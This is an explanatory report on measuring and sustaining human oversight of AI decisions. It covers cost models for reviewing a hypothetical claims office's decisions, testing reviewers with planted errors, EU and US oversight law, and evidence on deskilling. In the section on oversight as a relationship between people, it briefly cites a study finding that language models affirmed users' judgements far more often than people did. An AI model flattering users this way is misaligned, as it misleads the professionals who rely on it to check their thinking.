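To find out whether its reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation has to measure the share of errors they catch. It also has to know what share they need to catch, because review takes staff time and reviewers change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

A hypothetical claims office uses a model that decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 5% of them wrong. A wrong decision costs €400 on average, whether the office pays a claim it should have refused or refuses one it should have paid. Each review costs €6. The reviewers catch 30% of the model's errors and wrongly reverse 1% of its correct decisions.

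### What review is worth

The office can have people review every claim, or only the 2,000 that its software marks as most doubtful. Those 2,000 contain 70% of the errors.

| Step | Review all 10,000 | Review the doubtful 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among them | 500 | 350 |
| Errors caught (30%) | 150 | 105 |
| Saving, at €400 each | €60,000 | €42,000 |
| Correct decisions among them | 9,500 | 1,650 |
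| Correct decisions wrongly reversed (1%) | 95 | 16.5 |
| Cost of those, at €400 each | €38,000 | €6,600 |
| Cost of reviewing, at €6 each | €60,000 | €12,000 |
| Result per month | **−€38,000** | **+€23,400** |

With full review, staff time and wrongful reversals cost €98,000 a month. Each extra percentage point on the catch rate corrects five more errors and saves €2,000, so the reviewers would have to catch 49% of errors for the office to break even. With costs added, the earlier formula for how review changes accuracy (*e* is the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct decisions spoiled) becomes

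value of one review = €400 × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*] − €6

Selective review would be better even if staff time were free, because it leaves about 412 wrong decisions a month, compared with 445 (500 − 150 + 95) under full review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, likewise concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

The other 8,000 claims still contain 150 errors, but the office would lose €61,400 by reviewing them too. Reviewing unflagged cases may be worthwhile elsewhere. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food benefits in which an AI system flags suspect cases. If reviewers correct 60% of the real errors it flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 reach it if they also carry out ordinary reviews. The numbers are almost the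 same, 17 and 25, if reviewers correct 80% but the AI flags only 60% of the errors it could detect. Poor reviewing is therefore about as harmful as poor detection, but organisations tend to test only the software.

The €400 average also combines two kinds of error with different consequences. An overpayment costs the office money, while a wrongful refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. An office that cares about this difference should assign a separate cost to each kind of error and measure a catch rate for each.

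### What approval rates hide

Many organisations know little about their human review beyond how often reviewers approve the model's decisions. With full review, the reviewers in the example approve 97.6% of decisions. A perfect reviewer would approve 95%, but so would someone who rejected every twentieth claim without reading it. On average, that person would catch 25 errors and reverse 475 correct decisions.

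An approval rate of 100% is more informative, but only over many cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. But if the error rate is 5%, a batch of 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors. At the same error rate, a reviewer who has approved 500 claims in a row has probably let about 25 errors through.

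### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To measure the catch rate directly, the office needs known errors. It can take claims whose correct outcome it has already established, replace the model's decision with a wrong one and mix these claims into the ordinary queue. A supervisor keeps a list of the planted decisions and stops them from taking effect. Airports do something similar when their scanners add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag.

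If the reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 22% to 40%. That range is narrow enough to choose between the two plans, because full review would still lose €18,000 a month at 40%, and selective review would still gain €12,200 at 22%. An office would have to plant about 320 errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

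The share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse also needs measuring, and a small sample can be badly misleading. If reviewers reverse 2 of 200 decisions known to be correct, the confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. At 3.6%, the gain from selective review shrinks from €23,400 to about €6,000.

### Telling inability from reluctance

Reviewers can have a low catch rate because they don't see the errors, or because they see something odd and approve the decision anyway. The first group needs better information or training, and the second needs a reason to speak up. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates these two causes.

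The theory assumes that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong decisions arouse more on average, but the two sets overlap, so some correct decisions look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. Ability is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations and called *d*′ (d-prime). It follows from the two rates the office has measured:

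*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful reversal rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the claims office, *z*(0.30) is −0.52 and *z*(0.01) is −2.33, so *d*′ is about 1.8. A second team might also catch 30% of errors but wrongly reverse 20% of correct decisions. Its *d*′ would be 0.3, so its members could hardly tell right decisions from wrong ones.

The threshold comes from the same two numbers:

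lean towards approval = −½ × [*z*(0.30) + *z*(0.01)] ≈ 1.4

Zero would mean no lean either way, so these reviewers lean strongly towards approval. Without this lean, they would catch about 82% of errors but also reverse 18% of correct decisions, which with full review would be some 1,750 wrongful reversals a month.

Some reluctance to object is therefore sensible when errors are rare, because most faint suspicions are false alarms. With full review, the best threshold for objecting is a little higher than the one reviewers use, and the office would still lose about €35,000 a month. Reviewers should object more readily than they do in the doubtful 2,000 cases, where 17.5% of decisions are wrong. At the best threshold for these cases, they would catch about 52% of errors, wrongly reverse about 4% of correct decisions and raise the gain from €23,400 to roughly €34,000. A manager might achieve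 part of this by telling reviewers how many decisions in that queue are usually wrong.

The calculation assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real reviewers. The office can check this by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion on a scale as well as to approve or object. The ratings also directly reveal reluctance to object, because a reviewer who rates the planted errors as suspicious but still approves them has noticed the problem.

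### How planted errors can mislead

The catch rate depends on which errors the office plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A test with many omissions would have made every system look worse. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

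Claims files can have omissions too, such as a missing medical report that the claim depends on. A claims office should base its planted errors on mistakes its model has made, in roughly the same proportions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI model as a reviewer of financial briefs, used realistic slips such as a figure from the wrong period or from another company. It also counted how many lines of the accounts the reviewer looked up. Counting the documents a claims reviewer opens would similarly distinguish someone who read the file and missed the error from someone who never opened it.

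Planting errors can also change the behaviour that the office wants to measure. Adding 100 of them to one month's queue of 2,000 raises the share of wrong decisions from 17.5% to about 21%, and people detect errors better when errors are more common. Spreading them over five months reduces this effect. Reviewers who suspect that errors have been planted may also object to more decisions, both correct and wrong. This raises the catch rate and the number of wrongful reversals, so the office should always report both.

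Checking real errors can show whether the planted ones were too easy. Two experienced colleagues reassess a random sample of reviewed claims without seeing the model's answer or the reviewer's. About 300 claims from the doubtful queue should contain around 50 model errors. If the reviewer caught 30% of those, the true catch rate would probably be between 19% and 44%. This method takes much more work than planting errors, and it fails where experts disagree about the right answer.

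Mitchell and colleagues warned that such monitoring can turn into surveillance of staff. Individual scores are also too imprecise to rank reviewers by. A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 52%, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorers would mostly be punishing people for bad luck. An office can avoid much of both problems by telling staff that planted errors exist and reporting results for the team as a whole.

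### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and decisions about public benefits. A system used by a claims office that pays state benefits would probably be included. For private insurers, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so whether it covers an insurer's claims system would need closer legal analysis.

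Human involvement does not affect whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), which describes the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft guidelines are not binding and cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

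Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
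- stop the system safely.

The Act sets a stricter rule for one use of AI, identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people affected by its decisions that they use it. Neither article places a separate duty on the individual overseer.

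Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay *aware* of automation bias, which is weaker than requiring them to resist it. A provider could technically meet this requirement with an on-screen warning. But flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after they had 20 hours of training on AI.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to national authorities being set up slowly.

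### What would count as proof

Organisations often offer paperwork as evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to exercise independent judgement.

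Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the problems with two ways regulators could check human oversight, checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, but neither fact shows that anyone catches errors. An experiment would show whether people catch errors, but it takes skill and money, its results may not apply to another workplace, and somebody has to decide when to repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer.

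For a claims office, cost is a weak objection to testing reviewers with planted errors. Reviewing 100 of them takes €600 of staff time, plus preparation, and the result shows whether the office loses €38,000 a month or gains €23,400. The objection is much stronger for a small company with few decisions, or where fairness is at issue and people disagree about which outputs are wrong.

The draft European standard may settle part of the question. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The public could comment until 7 October 2026. If the testing clause stays in the final version, companies that follow the standard will need more than a training certificate. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has also published a practical guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

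### Nominal involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate European law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

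Token human approval does not exempt an organisation from the rule. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023 to Uber drivers who had lost access to the app over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

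In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that supply scores. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a person who had been refused a bank loan. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The supplier of such a score therefore can't avoid the rule just because a bank employee makes the final decision.

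The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives similar practical advice without interpreting the law. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it made the decisions alone. It also notes that staff may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

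The claims office's more profitable plan leaves 8,000 claims a month without human review. Refusing one of these may be a solely automated decision with a significant effect, which Article 22 restricts. The office could let the model pay claims by itself and send every proposed refusal to a person, or it could rely on one of the article's exceptions and offer human review on request. The first option changes which claims people see, so the office would have to recalculate the gain. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the text in force.

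### American rules on refusing treatment

Some American rules require a person to make or review a particular decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when reviewing requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Similarly, the federal rules for Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older and disabled people, require, as revised in 2023, that a physician or other professional with suitable expertise review such a refusal before the insurer issues it.

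These rules are clearer than the AI Act about who must decide, but they don't guarantee that the person reads the file, and a regulator who checks only for a doctor's signature can't tell whether they did. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, signing them in batches after a simple program found mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna disputed this account.

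### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that such requirements can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They often fail to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and many of their overrides make decisions less accurate. Yet the promise of oversight reassures the public, so governments can adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise meet more resistance. The claims office, for example, could truthfully advertise that a person reviews every claim, even though seven errors in ten get through.

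Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a public body uses an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the case and reject it.

Green's first premise is arguably too general. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores because they had their own information about each family. But nobody could have known this without checking, which supports Green's demand for evidence. A more serious objection is that a strict burden of proof protects whatever the public body does now. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, so a long delay in adopting a good algorithm could also do harm. A fair procedure would test the existing process in the same way.

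People can also oversee an AI system as a whole, beyond checking single cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct individual outputs from those who study the system's behaviour over time and can have it retrained or redesigned. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an analyst who finds that a model mishandles one type of claim may achieve more than a reviewer who catches some of its errors one at a time. Green's evidence about individual reviewers is of little use in judging the analyst's work.

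### People who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person overseeing a system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice for such an emergency.

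An overseer can therefore have responsibility without control, a danger Gaube and colleagues also stress. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

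People may be more likely to blame a doctor for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They presented more than 1,300 mock jurors with invented malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. In November 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the results alongside doctors' demands for legal protection.

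In both cases the AI was right and the patient came to serious harm. The experiment does not show how jurors treat a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation, and real juries hear experts and deliberate. It does suggest that doctors take on a personal risk when they disagree with an AI system, and they may respond by ordering unnecessary scans. In signal detection terms, fear of liability changes their threshold for disagreeing but not their ability to spot errors. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) sees the same conflict in the AI Act, which requires a person who can override the AI while the systems around that person punish overriding.

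Courts and employers can reduce the risk. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, examined whether the radiologist's own conduct matters. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could lower the perceived liability, though this helps only doctors who have time to do it. The American Medical Association wants legislation that shields clinicians when AI products harm patients, and wants developers to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A complete shield would give doctors less reason to check the AI, because they could never be liable for following it.

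### Oversight as a relationship between people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) thinks that both the law and its critics focus too much on one person facing one machine. Banks draws on sociology to argue that expertise exists in relationships, so a professional's ability to oversee an AI system depends on the people around them, including colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect.

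Banks fears that AI will weaken the first of these relationships. Professionals who receive a confident answer from a model have less reason to ask a colleague, and may grow less used to criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Developers need to study how professionals work, and professionals can help them by correcting data and explaining what an output means in practice.

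This account fits what Collins found about laboratories, where scientists learned to build a laser through contact with people who had one. It also exposes a weakness in the claims-office test, which measures each reviewer's answers as if nobody asked a colleague for advice. But Banks doesn't measure whether good relationships improve oversight, and reviewers who have them can still catch few errors. Reviewers who trust one another may all have learned to approve the same kind of error. The office could test the idea by letting some reviewers discuss doubtful claims and comparing their results on planted errors with those of reviewers who work alone.

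Claimants know things about their own cases that neither the model nor the reviewer does, and an appeal is one way to tell the office. People who wrongly lose a payment may appeal if they have the time and understand the letter, but those who wrongly receive one rarely do. An office that learned only from appeals would therefore gradually teach its reviewers to approve too many claims.

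## Keeping people able to judge

A claims reviewer who can spot a wrong decision probably learned to do so by deciding claims. Once a model decides them, that reviewer gets less practice, and colleagues hired later may never decide a claim unaided. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, also warn of "never skilling", where newcomers never acquire the ability. An organisation can have either problem without the other.

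### How automation removes practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Bainbridge wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the remainder to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
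2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily the more often they use it. Classroom teaching without practice is soon forgotten.
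4. The operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an emergency allows no such preparation.
5. The system usually hands over control when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

The most reliable systems therefore give their operators the least practice, and may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

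The argument applies less strongly where people can stop the work and think. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A claims office can usually leave a doubtful claim until the next day, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation cannot wait that long. Both still need the knowledge to judge, because extra time is little help to a claims handler who never learned what a suspicious claim looks like.

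### Endoscopists working without their AI

Some of the most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched the system on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

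The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months or so before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This 6-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Busier doctors may have hurried. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it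 had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance.

Another figure in the study raises the same doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%, although such systems had raised detection by about 8 points in earlier trials. The doctors may have become worse even with help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials were already used to having it.

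A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
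|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved over the image less when they used AI. If that is the cause, the Polish doctors may have been looking less actively without having lost any skill. Either way, patients examined on the days without AI would be worse off.

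*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists that also found no decline. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling among experienced professionals is therefore plausible but far from established.

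### Learning with an AI that can do the task

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new is stronger. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment they ran for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

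Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, though the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their scores were furthest behind on debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which probably taught them how to debug.

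Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
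| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later. The assistant was a chat program running GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from an agent, which they wouldn't need to ask as many questions.

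Experiments with other tasks have found similar effects. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a paper on newcomers to open-source software, cites a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems, but scored 17% lower than other students in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

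The evidence from medical education is harder to interpret. Ong and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 111 students answered 25 diagnostic questions. Correct AI explanations did not improve their accuracy, while misleading ones lowered it. In a separate study, 372 students used AI under supervision during a year on hospital wards, and those who engaged with it more went on to report better critical thinking. Self-reports are weak evidence of skill, but supervision may well make a difference.

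All these experiments are short or small. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' usage records cover millions of people, but they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

### Why junior work passes on judgement

Suppose a junior planner drafts next month's rota. The ward manager changes three shifts and explains that one nurse compromised on shifts last Christmas and another is struggling with nights. Without a flawed draft to correct, the manager might never have thought to mention these facts or how much they mattered. After many such corrections, the junior planner begins to anticipate them. If a model writes the draft instead, the manager corrects the model, and the junior planner doesn't learn from the corrections.

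Junior tasks suit this kind of teaching because they come up often and a senior colleague can correct mistakes before they do harm. The work is also useful, so it covers part of the cost of training beginners. If a model does the same work more cheaply, the employer still bears the cost of training but gets no immediate return. Trained employees may also leave for a competitor, so each company has reason to let others do the teaching.

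In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide models an economy where novices acquire tacit knowledge by working with experts. In the model, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but the next generation learns less, which slows later growth. Ide roughly estimates the loss at 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points of annual growth in the United States. AI assistants that give novices access to expertise can offset part of this loss, but they also reduce the incentive to learn by doing. Because the model assumes that people learn through entry-level work, it can't show whether another kind of training would work as well.

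Hiring data are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. Rousse and Scapini cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found that employment in jobs exposed to AI had fallen most at entry level, while senior jobs held up. They also cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who attribute the decline in junior jobs mainly to slower hiring. Critics blame higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom after the pandemic. A company that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone, so a fall concentrated among young workers doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. The supply of future experts depends less on the cause than on whether the jobs come back.

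### Experts who direct AI

Rousse and Scapini think expertise is becoming "orchestration", the ability to direct AI systems and answer for work one could not have produced alone. They add three stages to the Dreyfus brothers' model of skill, for people who already know their field. In "awakening", experts realise that their experience no longer covers the situation. In "calibration", they learn through practice where the AI is reliable. In "reimagination", they ask whether the work should keep its present form.

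Their main example is Maya, an accountant with 15 years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code and it failed. She made progress once she asked it to explain the steps, and she checked every result against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed when one result covered the whole year instead of the days she had requested. A controller in Mexico City, whom she met through an online group, helped her organise the data.

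Maya could direct the AI because she had learned accounting before she used it. This is one anonymised case from a project that one of the authors led, so it can't show how often such efforts succeed. Maya resembles Bainbridge's supervisors, who relied on skills from an earlier way of working. Rousse and Scapini recognise that people who start their careers with AI may lack such skills, and propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship" for them. A novice accountant would do some reconciliations by hand and spend the rest of the training comparing AI output with known examples, working out why it failed, and hearing from a mentor why a particular answer is or isn't good enough.

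This could expose beginners to far more cases than they would meet in ordinary work. But someone has to decide how many reconciliations by hand are enough, and Rousse and Scapini give no figure. They have not tested the proposal.

### When AI passes on what experts know

AI can also help beginners acquire experts' knowledge. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI assistant trained on past conversations suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. As Shen and Tamkin report, the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved by 15% on average, and less experienced workers gained most. When software failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before they started using it, which suggests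 they had learned from it.

Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment likewise found that novices gave better replies after reading guidance a model had drawn from experts' work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients would suggest, because three naturally careful doctors could have produced the difference.

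Gains do not always last. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it. The difference may be due to how much of the task people still did themselves. The trainee endoscopists handled the instrument and inspected the bowel, and the support agents dealt with many similar problems and chose what to send. The consultants and the programmers who let the assistant write everything had help with work they could not do.

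The support assistant also depended on solutions that good agents had worked out before it existed. If everyone follows its suggestions, fewer people will work out new ones for it to learn from. A company can reduce this risk by sending unfamiliar problems to its best agents without a suggested reply and adding their answers to the training data.

### Which skills to keep

Some abilities are not worth preserving. Ong and colleagues recall fears in the 1960s that calculators would ruin students' mathematics, which proved unfounded because schools put more emphasis on reasoning. They add that the comparison is imperfect, since AI now also does some of the interpretation and judgement. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax will matter less when AI can supply it.

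An organisation needs to keep a skill if people must do the task when the AI is unavailable, or if they need the skill to recognise bad output. A planner may safely forget how to count rest days by hand if a program checks them reliably, but still needs to know which arrangements staff will find unfair. The skills people can safely lose are sometimes hard to separate from the ones they need. Programmers may no longer need to write routine code, but writing it and making mistakes is one way they learn to debug.

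Employers can also give people different work. When IKEA introduced an AI assistant for routine customer questions, it retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior-design advisers, according to Rousse and Scapini. This gave experienced staff a new use for their knowledge of customers, but it did not keep them in practice at answering routine questions.

### Ways to keep people in practice

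For skills worth keeping, the main options differ in cost and in how much evidence supports them.

| Measure | What it costs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Time, and poorer results wherever the AI is better | Uncertain. It may not prevent a decline while people use AI the rest of the time. |
| Rotation between reviewing and doing the task | Handovers, and less time to become good at either job | A reasonable way to share out practice, but these studies did not test it |
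| Simulated or past cases | Staff time and preparation, plus expensive equipment where fast reactions matter | Well suited to rare events, but nobody can simulate a fault they do not know about |
| Protected junior tasks | Wages for work a model could do, and senior staff's time for corrections | Rousse and Scapini propose them without a test |
| AI that gives hints and explanations before answers | Slower work than full delegation | Supported by the mathematics experiment, and consistent with the programmers' results |

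Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, so staff may welcome the practice. In an office, working by hand can take little extra time. If a rota takes six hours by hand and one hour with a model, a planner who makes two a year by hand spends ten extra hours.

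This measure may not be enough on its own. After the AI arrived, the doctors in the Polish study still did 47% of the examinations in the analysis without it. If the AI did cause their detection to fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, such as a colleague reviewing the recording and pointing out what the doctor missed.

Past cases provide feedback with less effort, because the organisation already knows the outcomes. Staff can decide each case before they see its outcome, and beginners can discuss their answers with someone experienced. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator was enough to teach how a process normally behaves. For unfamiliar faults, operators should practise general ways of solving problems, since it makes little sense to train people only to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

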